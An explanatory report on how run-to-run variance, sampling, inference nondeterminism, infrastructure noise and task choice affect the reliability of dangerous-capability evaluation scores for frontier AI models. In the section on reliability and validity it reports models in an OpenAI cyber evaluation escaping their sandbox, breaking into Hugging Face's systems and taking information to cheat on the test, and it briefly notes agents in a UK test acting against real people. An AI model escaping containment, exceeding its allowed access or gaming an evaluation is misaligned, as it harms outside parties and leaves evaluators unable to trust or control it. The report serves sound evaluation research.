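# Run-to-run variance and the reliability of dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models

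## What these evaluations measure and what one score leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members build the most advanced ("frontier") models, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people who oversee it. The cheapest evaluations are question sets that software can mark quickly. Agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools to work through a task over many steps, cost more. The most expensive are studies in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with and without a model's help.

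*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges, but a model that can break into a network may need little else, because the whole operation takes place on computers.

Developers test their own models, usually before release, and outside evaluators test some of them again. The best known of these evaluators is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023. It has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September, Kelly relayed reports that the institute would not get OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models (*OpenAI and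 Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Evaluators who depend on voluntary access cannot count on a second session with the same model. Testing can also stop for safety reasons. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and it resumed most of its work only around the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

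Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that name capability thresholds, levels of capability at which a developer (or a regulator) requires extra safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Google DeepMind. The developer ties each threshold to a measurable score on a suite of evaluation tasks. If the model stays below that score, the developer typically argues, mainly on that evidence, that the model lacks the capability and does not need the extra safeguards.

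### One run, from prompt to score

In an invented but typical cyber task, an evaluator builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack, and hides a random string of characters on one of its inner servers. The prompt describes the starting point and the available tools and tells the model to return the string.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The scaffold extracts a command from the model's text, executes it on the range and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next command. This loop continues until the model submits an answer, gives up, or exhausts its token budget, the cap on how many tokens (word fragments) it may read and write in one run. A run is one complete attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a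 trial.

A program, another model or a person then grades the run. Here, a short program compares the submitted string with the hidden one and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation, so a sound grader checks the database.

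The evaluator repeats this for the other tasks in the set. One pass through the set is a benchmark run, and the share of successes is the score. Some evaluators convert the score into a time horizon, which is the task length at which they predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human.

An evaluation score depends on the model, the scaffold, the prompt and the budget together. The developer may also have tested a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and released a later one. Because the setup affects the score, evaluators put much of their work into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries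 and the European Union, warns that weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities, and that tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score can inflate it. It suggests, as a rough starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the score. That split is sensible for a benchmark of a thousand questions, but it would leave only two or three scored tasks in a suite of ten long cyber tasks.

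### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it would recur, and valid if it measures the capability that the evaluator set out to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task, such as one whose grader checks for a file in a location that the instructions don't mention. A score of zero on such a task is reliable, but it is close to worthless as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

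High scores can also mislead. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a warning about both capability and misalignment. Any score earned with that information is invalid, even though the theft itself demonstrated a great deal of cyber skill.

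Evaluators also distinguish construct validity, which is whether the tasks capture the concept at all, from external validity, which is whether the results carry over to the world outside the test. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires external validity, internal validity (roughly, that the result is free of errors in the test itself) and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* has the same aims.

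Repeating a test reduces only some of the error in its score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, start from the classical model of educational testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus a random error that averages zero. Under that model, enough repetitions bring the average as close to the true score as needed. For AI models, they add terms for shifts caused by the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. These shifts remain when the evaluator repeats the run unchanged, so a hundred runs with an ill-suited prompt give a precise estimate only of how the model does with that prompt.

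"Reliability" can also describe the agent rather than the test. An erratic agent is unreliable in this sense, but an evaluator can still measure its success rate quite precisely with enough runs.

Even if the test is valid, one score leaves three questions open: whether the same model would get the same score if it repeated the same tasks, whether the score would change if each run could go on longer, and whether it would still hold some months after the test.

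Recurrence is the easiest to check, but evaluators often skip it. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results when the same model repeats the same tasks under the same settings. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. They found that a score from one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. These runs tested ordinary coding work, with far more repetition than dangerous-capability evaluations normally get. Task-sampling variance, by contrast, is the spread that comes from choosing these tasks rather than similar ones. Evaluators express such uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

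The length of the run matters because many models do better when they can use more tokens. If ten runs all fail at a budget of one million tokens, the result is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the model would succeed with ten million.

Evaluators use "drift" to mean a change over time in the measured performance of a deployed model or system. A company can change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations, and a new one after any material change in performance.

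### Three ways to count successes

The simplest score is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Two related scores describe results over several runs.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once with a hundred attempts at each. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, also averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer service, where an agent that gets a refund right two times out of three is of little use.

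To estimate these, an evaluator makes m runs at each task, with m at least as large as k, and counts the c runs that succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Then:

- pass@1 = the average over tasks of c / m
- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of groups of k runs that can be chosen from the m recorded runs. C(m − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures, so subtracting their share from 1 gives the share with at least one success. C(c, k) is the number of groups that contain only successes.

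Chen and colleagues show that plugging the observed rate c/m into 1 − (1 − c/m)^k gives a biased estimate. With one success in ten runs and k = 5, this method gives 41%, while the counting formula gives 50%. The estimate is too low on average because the formula is curved, so overestimates and underestimates of the success rate do not cancel. In a safety test, underestimating is the worse error because it can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

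A worse mistake is to apply such a formula to the average over all tasks, as though every task were equally hard. For example, models A and B both have a pass@1 of 50% if A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while B solves each task half the time.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Suppose Model A solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks on every run, while Model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on each run. Both solve about half the tasks on a single run, so one score cannot distinguish them. A second run begins to show the difference, because Model A solves exactly the same tasks again and Model B's result changes on about half of them. Over five runs, Model B has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of failing a given task every time, and the same chance of solving it every time.

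*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of average accuracy and proposes a measure of consistency across runs. The measure is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's observed success rate on a task. It equals 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in its broader measures of reliability.

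Real models fall between the two extremes. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored about 61% on pass^1 and about 25% on pass^8. A type A model would have stayed at 61%, and a type B model would have dropped to 2%. The mixture varies by model and kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work with three attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3 on one group of tasks, so each task in the group came out the same way all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the same group.

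The number that matters depends on who is using the model and for what. Someone attacking a network can usually try again and only needs to get in once, so pass@k describes the threat more closely. Even a small chance of success grows with repeated attempts. One example problem from Chen and colleagues had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. Five independent attempts would solve it about 2.5% of the time, and a hundred about 39%.

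Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. In a break-in, the attacker can recognise success because they either get access or do not. A novice with five candidate laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, may be unable to tell which it is, in which case pass@5 overstates how much the model helps. Failed attempts can also cost money or alert a defender. The choice of k is therefore an assumption about the attacker's patience and resources, and evaluators should state it as one.

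*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as an upper bound on success over repeated attempts. It treats pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as a lower bound on consistent performance. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a user who needs dependable work, and it would also be relevant for some attackers, those who must stay hidden and could be exposed by a single mistake. Most agent benchmarks report single-run scores, which don't show the gap between the two measures.

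### The two directions of error

If a dangerous-capability score is too low, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs, and nobody can undo the release if the model's weights are downloadable. If the score is too high, the developer loses time or builds protections the model doesn't need. The first mistake is worse, but the second can weaken security as well as waste money. CSIS argues that defenders should have cyber-capable models before attackers do, and a needless delay makes that less likely.

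Testing also tends to underestimate capability. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with the scaffold, budget and evaluator effort used. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers. Mean accuracy suits typical performance, but for risk assessment the International Network mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative. If an attacker can retry, that is a reason to report pass@k at a large k alongside pass@1.

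Low scores are usually the dangerous ones, but a score that is too high can also lead to a mistaken release if it belongs to the model used for comparison. Developers often clear a new model by showing that it scores below an older one they have already judged safe to release, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. Suppose the older model's true success rate is 40% but it happens to score 46%, while the new model's true rate is 44% but it happens to score 42%. The new model is released because it looks weaker, although it is actually stronger. The overestimate of the old model and the underestimate of the new one both contributed to the mistake.

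## Why identical runs give different results

Scores vary when an evaluator repeats the same test under the same settings, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one even when nobody makes a mistake. The randomness comes from token sampling, the arithmetic behind it, the machine the agent works on, and the grader. Researchers have measured it mostly on coding, office and research tasks. Agentic tests of dangerous capabilities run the same kind of loop, so the same mechanisms should apply, but the percentages may differ.

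### Choosing the next token

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

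Suppose only two tokens are possible and one scores a point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, this share approaches 100%, so at "temperature 0" the software skips the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

An agent's run can contain many thousands of these draws, so two runs at an ordinary temperature almost never produce the same text. Runs at temperature 0 usually differ too, although they should be identical.

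### Arithmetic and server load

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes each token's score from many long sums, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is selected.

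*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes differences between identical runs to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and the server's programs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Engineers often blame the graphics chips (GPUs) instead, because their parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but He repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

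To see the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". He then rewrote the server's programs so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand answers came out the same. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions of the fix.

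*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, change a model's answers at temperature 0. An evaluator who repeats a test a year later on newer chips may therefore get different text from an unchanged model.

Evaluators could adopt He's fix if they run the model on their own hardware, but not if they reach it through a company's servers, where they can't control how the arithmetic is done. Even with the fix, a repeatable result may not represent how the model usually performs. If a model would solve a task 30% of the time at its usual temperature, a deterministic setup will show either success every time or failure every time, so ten matching results provide no more evidence than one.

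### The machine the agent works on

A question-and-answer test ends when the model has written its answer, but an agent also installs software, runs programs and waits for results. Any of these steps can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors. Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

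Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits, from the strict one to none. Machine errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. As the limit rose to three times the recommended allowance, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because more memory let agents use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works under a generous limit but crashes the container under a tight one. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

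The 6-point gap is not strictly run-to-run variance, because a generous memory limit and a tight one make two different tests. The crashes are random, since a momentary spike in memory use near a hard limit can end one run but not the next. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it did not measure this. Outside evaluators mostly can't reserve hardware for their tests, as a developer can, so their measurements of the same model are noisier.

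The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Benchmark maintainers can reduce the effect. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

Some failures remove runs from the results. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 4.6% of the benchmark. Such losses can bias a score. When Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried out a benchmark of short and long tasks, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones. Because the remaining runs were the easy ones, the apparent success rate was inflated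 by as much as 15%.

### The grader

A grading program always gives the same verdict on the same output, but a language model acting as judge may not, because it also samples its tokens. Khanal and his co-authors used programs wherever they could to keep the judge's randomness out of their measurements. Grading with a program is harder when the output is a written report or an image. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on business software, used programs to check databases and files but a model to grade open-ended work.

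Programs make a different kind of error, which repetition does not expose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark, are broken. OpenAI stresses that accurate measurements matter for its safety decisions as well as its product decisions. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May, repaired 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Agents then solved several tasks that no agent had solved before, and no unsolved task remained.

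A faulty grader can also make results vary between runs. If a task has two valid solutions and the grader accepts only one, an agent that sometimes uses the other will get inconsistent scores even if it solves the task every time.

### Sixty thousand runs of a coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified that show the combined effect of these sources. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and automated tests grade each attempt. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. Each of the twelve resulting configurations went through the whole benchmark ten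 times.

The table gives the average score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation, which is roughly how far one benchmark run typically falls from that average.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
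| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten benchmark runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across setups. It was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. A developer who ran it once could have published either figure. Published improvements of two or three points may be due entirely to chance when each score comes from a single run.

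Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row, and in four rows it rose. Each figure comes from only ten benchmark runs, so the increases could be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, which is too much to be due to chance. The drop apparently occurred because the model solves more problems when its attempts vary. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to reduce noise may get a score that is just as noisy and far too low.

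Averaging over 500 tasks also hides how much results on individual tasks vary between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so five runs typically gave mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share was 27.1%. These reversals mostly cancel out on a large benchmark, but in a suite of ten tasks each one moves the score by ten points.

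### How one token changes the outcome

A model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier output and the results of commands it has run. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities for the next token differ too. Sooner or later the difference in wording leads to a different command, which returns a different result, and that result becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step.

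Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs in nano-agent and found that the two runs first differed within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the model's recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding medians were the 9th and 32nd tokens.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the website-building toolkit Django, so that a program could loop over a Paginator's pages. Both runs wrote the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began to say that it would search for the Paginator class, and the other that it would check the Django source code. The first run guessed the file, searched only inside it, and failed because it put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory,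 read more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place, and passed.

This example does not prove that the 94th token caused the different results. Many later choices differed too, and the first run might have recovered from its narrow search. To test the token's effect, someone would have to restart the model many times from just after each version of the token and compare the success rates.

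Runs that differ in wording often give answers with the same meaning. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions, ten times each, to a working Adobe system that answers questions from product documentation. A judging model compared every pair of answers to the same question and rated about three quarters of the pairs equivalent in meaning. Among the pairs that disagreed, the system's actions first differed in the search for documents in 43.9% of cases, and in the number of searches launched at the start in 20.1%. The system found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

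An experiment that removed a run's early text gives better evidence that this text steers the rest of the run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, a Microsoft Research study, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave agents research and engineering problems that took hours or days. In one condition they deleted the agent's conversation from time to time but kept its files, which raised the average score over eleven tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a shape-packing problem, they restarted four copies of an agent from the same files with an empty conversation. Three continued with the old approach. The fourth switched to a new one in its first submission and finished with a score of 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median ordinary run. The conversation evidently ties an agent to its early ideas, and the files probably do too, since three of the four copies kept the old approach without the conversation.

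The scaffolds in the SWE-bench experiment kept the whole conversation, so the experiment did not test compaction, which many working agents use to replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Compaction might stop an agent's early wording from influencing its later steps, or it might add random variation because of what the summary leaves out. Cai and colleagues' agents did compact their conversations, and separate runs still settled at very different scores.

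### Stronger models

None of the three models in the SWE-bench experiment is near the frontier today. Better models are steadier on average, at least on easy work, but not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each got at least one variant right in every family. On average, they got all four variants right in 85.8% of families.

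Much of that drop is compounding, since four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 88.5% of the time. But the drop also shows that the failures are scattered. If each model had always failed a few families and handled the rest perfectly, the strict score would have stayed close to 97%. The exam is a limited measure of run-to-run variance. Its strict score mixes differences between runs with differences in wording. The researchers also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which favors prompts that models sometimes fail. And the exam doesn't involve tools or long sequences of steps.

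The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the Princeton group behind Rabanser and Kapoor's paper, report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Their token use also varied a great deal, so under a fixed token budget the same model may finish comfortably in one run and run out in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, and so more ways for their runs to differ. That is plausible, but the findings don't include a test of it.

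### Whether longer tasks vary more

Bjarnason and colleagues infer from the early splits that variance grows with the length of a run. However, their experiment did not vary length, and runs whose text diverges can still end in the same outcome.

*SaaS-Bench* seems to support them. It has 106 tasks across 23 business applications, and most take an agent more than 100 steps. Shi and colleagues reset the software to the same state before each run. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% all three times. For the four models that the researchers ran repeatedly, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt. They explain that a longer task gives a run more chances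 to go wrong, and they state that variance is highest on complex tasks that involve several applications. They illustrate this with cases but do not measure it, and the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring it because only seven of its tasks use a single application.

For a task that ends in pass or fail, simple mathematics limits the claim. If the probability of success is p, the variance of one run's result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The length of the task does not appear in the formula and can matter only by changing p. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step:

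| Steps | Chance of success | Variance of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 |

Lengthening the task first raises the variance and then lowers it, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent.

Measured variation between runs shows the same rise and fall. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested a set of simulated physical tasks at four lengths, with three runs at each length. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, while the standard deviation between runs went from 6 percentage points to 17, 23 and back to 6. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with up to 32 runs at each setting. They gave three small Qwen models a logic puzzle in sizes from 10 to 100,000 variables. Runs agreed when the puzzle was trivial or far too hard,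 and differed most when the model achieved about half of what a specialised solver could.

The largest direct study of task length reports results that point in both directions. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, which would take a person anything from under five minutes to over two hours. For each model they divided the variance on tasks of more than half an hour by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models and between 0.26 and 0.71 for the three weakest. They read a high ratio as a mark of capability. But they calculated the variance across tasks, so it also contains the differences in difficulty between one task and another. And the formula p(1 − p), applied to nothing more than each model's average success rates, comes close to reproducing their ratios:

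| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio from p(1 − p) | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Task length affects run-to-run variance mostly by changing how often a model succeeds. The strong models vary more on long tasks because their success rate falls from nearly 100% towards 50%, where results vary most, while the weak models vary less because theirs falls towards zero.

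*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that straying from the usual sequence of tools did more damage on shorter tasks, perhaps because longer tasks leave more room to recover, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The number of steps an agent takes can be a misleading measure of task length, because failures add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. In a plot of variance against steps taken, some runs may therefore be long because they went wrong.

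The claim could more easily be true of tasks with graded scores. An average of 40 points can come from runs that all score 40, or from runs that score 0 and 80, so path dependence can widen the spread without moving the average. Cai and colleagues' research tasks are graded this way, and they are closer than a bug-fixing benchmark to what developers test when they ask whether a model could automate AI research. Eight runs of GPT-5.6-terra on one programming problem, all from the same starting point, levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and further computing time did not close the gap. Yet on another task in the same set, also hours long, repeated runs averaged 72.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.12. Scores on long runs evidently don't have to vary widely, though the two results are only loosely comparable because the scales differ from task to task.

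## Noise from the runs and noise from the choice of tasks

A model's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again or if the evaluator had chosen other tasks. More runs average out the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of tasks, so estimating a score's precision requires estimating the two effects separately. The mathematics applies to any pass-or-fail test. The measurements come mostly from ordinary benchmarks of software work, web search and computer use. The figures for suites of ten dangerous-capability tasks are calculations, because nobody has run such suites often enough to measure the two effects in them.

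### How the variance splits

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for language-model scores. Few developers published error bars at the time, although Meta had given simple ones for its Llama 3 models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates how well the model would do on that population.

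Take one task, on which the model succeeds with probability p. A single run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of K independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. If the evaluator also draws the task at random, p itself varies from draw to draw, and the variance of the task's average becomes Var[p] + E[p(1 − p)]/K. Here Var[p] is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the single-run variance averaged over tasks. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides everything by N:

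variance of the score = (Var[p] + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / N

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Adding runs shrinks only the term containing K, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression.

When K is 1, the two parts of the variance always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. Every task set with a 50% average therefore has the same total variance, and nobody can recover the division from one run per task. The division differs between real tests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed 22 language models on several question sets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set about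 simple tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, answers to the same question were more consistent in the table set than in the fallacy set, but the table questions differed more from one another.

### GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours

METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

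Suppose that p is 0.5 for every task in the mixed third. The average success rate is then 50%. Two thirds of the tasks have a p that lies 0.5 away from that average, so Var[p] is 2/3 × 0.25, or 1/6. Only the mixed third contributes run-to-run variance, so E[p(1 − p)] is 1/3 × 0.25, or 1/12. For a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| What the evaluator draws afresh | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
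|---|---|---|---|
| The runs only, on the same 100 tasks | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The runs and the tasks | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The top row shows how much the score could change if a colleague repeated the evaluation on the same 100 tasks, and ten runs per task remove almost all of that uncertainty. The bottom row applies to predicting how GPT-5 would do on other two-hour tasks. There, ten times as much compute narrows the 95% interval only from about ±10 points to about ±8.

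The value of 0.5 for the mixed tasks is a guess. If their success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the run-to-run figure for one run would fall from 2.9 points to 2.4, and the limit in the bottom row would rise from 4.1 to 4.4. METR makes six runs per task, so "every time" means six out of six. A model that solves a task 90% of the time will do that slightly more than half the time, so some of the tasks counted as solved "every time" probably belong with the mixed ones.

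With ten tasks instead of 100, the standard errors are all about three times as large. One run per task then gives a standard error of 9 points for the same tasks and 16 for new ones. Ten runs per task reduce it to 3 points for the same tasks but only to 13 for new ones. Ten runs on each of ten dangerous-capability tasks can therefore produce a score that barely changes when the evaluator repeats the test but is still a poor guide to the model's success rate on similar tasks.

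Some models get nearly the same result on each task every time, so repeating the runs adds little information. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, OpenAI's Astra attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two, and never on six. From those counts, the standard error of a single benchmark run is about 1 point if the tasks stay the same and nearly 5 points if new tasks are drawn. Averaging five runs per task barely lowers the larger figure.

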